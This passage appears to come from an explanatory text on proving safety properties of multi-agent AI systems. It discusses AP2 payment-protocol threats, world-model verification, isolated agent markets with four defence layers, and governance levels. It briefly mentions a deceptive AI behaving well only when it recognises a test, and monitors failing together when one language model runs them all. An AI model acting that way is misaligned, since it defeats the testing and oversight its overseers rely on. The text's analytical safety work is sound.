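AP2's signatures protect a transaction from the moment of signing, but not the catalogue entries, tool results and messages that led the agent to choose it. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) analysed the protocol with this gap in mind in *Beyond the Mandate*. They listed 48 threats, grouped them by the part of the protocol that each one corrupts, and rated their severity for five ways of deploying AP2. Eight threats reached the "high" level in at least one deployment.

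No complete public deployment of AP2 was available, so Aviv and colleagues built their own test system and demonstrated all eight there. Their results show that such failures are possible but give little indication of how common they will be. The list came from a structured search by experts, so it may not include every threat.

A short conventional program, similar to the bid filter described earlier, can enforce a spending limit. A signature can't guarantee that "the user gets suitable shoes", because it can't contain what the user would have thought of them. Users can narrow this gap with more precise mandates, for example by naming a brand and a size, but they would then do more of the agent's work themselves.

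Programs on a blockchain make payments automatically, so an error in their code can cost money before anyone intervenes. In November 2025 thieves exploited a flaw in how the code of Balancer, an exchange built from such programs, rounded numbers. They took more than $100 million, although several security firms had audited the code. Even a proof would have helped only if it covered the rounding, because a formula for exchange rates can be correct for exact numbers while the program that implements it pays out slightly too much each time it rounds.

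### Should the model grow or the world shrink?

In each of these cases, something that mattered lay outside the model or the rules. Researchers disagree about what to do about that.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes including more of the world in the model. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, including any uncertainty. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

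Advocates of formal proof argue mainly that tests are weakest where safety matters most. An attacker can look for a situation that the testers missed, and a deceptive AI system might behave well only when it recognises a test. A proof covers every situation that its model of the system allows.

Outsiders can also examine an explicit model. The designers of the incentive auction stated that their theorem applied to owners with one station, so anyone with a list of owners could see that this assumption was false. Doraszelski and colleagues used such a list to estimate the cost and propose a remedy. If the designers had only run tests with honest bidders, there would have been no stated assumption to check.

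Critics reply that no world model will be accurate enough for a guarantee, because any model of a physical system is an approximation. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a machine that makes DNA, with a proof that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. The proof would require a model that predicts what an arbitrary sequence of DNA can do to a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. Self-driving cars are much easier to model than bodies, and their manufacturers verify parts of the software, but none of them sells a car with a proof that it won't crash.

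Critics can point out that the first ACAS X proofs left out an intruder that changes its vertical speed, which is not unusual. But the model was still accurate enough to identify questionable advisories in a real system. The critics mainly object to the promise that a model can rule out all errors, and a model can be very useful for finding errors long before it is good enough to do that.

Their objection is also weaker for protocols than for DNA, because messages, bids and signatures are already symbols, which a model can describe exactly. A property such as "the buyer never announces two winners" involves no physics. The incentive auction and AP2 went wrong, or could go wrong, because of who the participants were and what they had been told, and a better simulation of the physical world would not have changed that. The objection applies in full when the property concerns a physical result,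 such as whether the parcel arrives undamaged.

Designers can restrict the agents' environment instead of enlarging the model. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider formal verification worthwhile but see the complexity of modern agent systems as a practical obstacle. They worry that a large group of agents could reach general intelligence even if no single agent has it. They propose that agents trade with one another in a market cut off from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data only through approved channels, and a person would check their output before it affected anything outside the market.

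This proposal appeals to anyone who wants to prove guarantees, because the operator of a closed market can keep the environment within the class that a guarantee covers. The operator can admit only registered agents, reject messages in the wrong format and hold payments until both sides have delivered. Each of these rules enforces an assumption that some theorem relies on.

Tomašev and colleagues include isolation in a defence with four layers: market design, the safety of each individual agent, monitoring and oversight, and regulation. They argue that the combination is robust if the layers fail for largely unrelated reasons. If each layer misses one problem in ten, all four together miss one in 10,000 when their failures are independent, but they can still miss one in ten when the same cause defeats them all. A market in which one language model runs the traders, the monitors and the auditors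 might be close to the second case.

Restricting agents' effects on the outside world also limits their usefulness. A carrier's agent that can't spend money or send a van can't deliver anything. Each approved channel exposes the system to part of the outside world, including whatever the proof did not model. Human approval works for a few large decisions a day but not for thousands of small ones. Companies would also be tempted to move to a rival market with fewer restrictions, unless regulators imposed the same restrictions on all markets.

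How far an environment can be narrowed depends on who controls it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three levels of control. They make no policy recommendations, but they identify who is able to act at each level. Their levels correspond fairly well to the kinds of guarantee in the earlier sections:

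| Level | Who sets the rules | A guarantee that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs all the agents | Programs derived from one workflow cannot deadlock |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept common rules | Fines for unopened bids stop an auctioneer from profiting by fake ones |
| Open environment | Nobody has authority over everyone | An agent's own spending limit holds, whatever the others do |

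Reid and colleagues stress that a single organisation has less control at each successive level. For open environments, they consider two settings. An organisation can tightly restrict what its own agents may do, or it can let general-purpose agents take part under rules from many overlapping sources. Any company can take the first option today, and one way is to put a verified filter on its agent's messages. But this protects only the company that uses it, and would not stop other agents from, for example, fixing prices or overwhelming a shared service with requests.

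The owners who withheld stations show why the choice between these levels matters. A marketplace for deliveries could adopt the rule that Doraszelski and colleagues proposed, or require all agents with the same owner to bid as one. Either rule works only if the operator knows who owns each agent. The FCC could find out who owned each station because broadcasting requires a licence. On an open network, one firm can register twenty agents under twenty names, so nobody can check whether a theorem about independent bidders applies.
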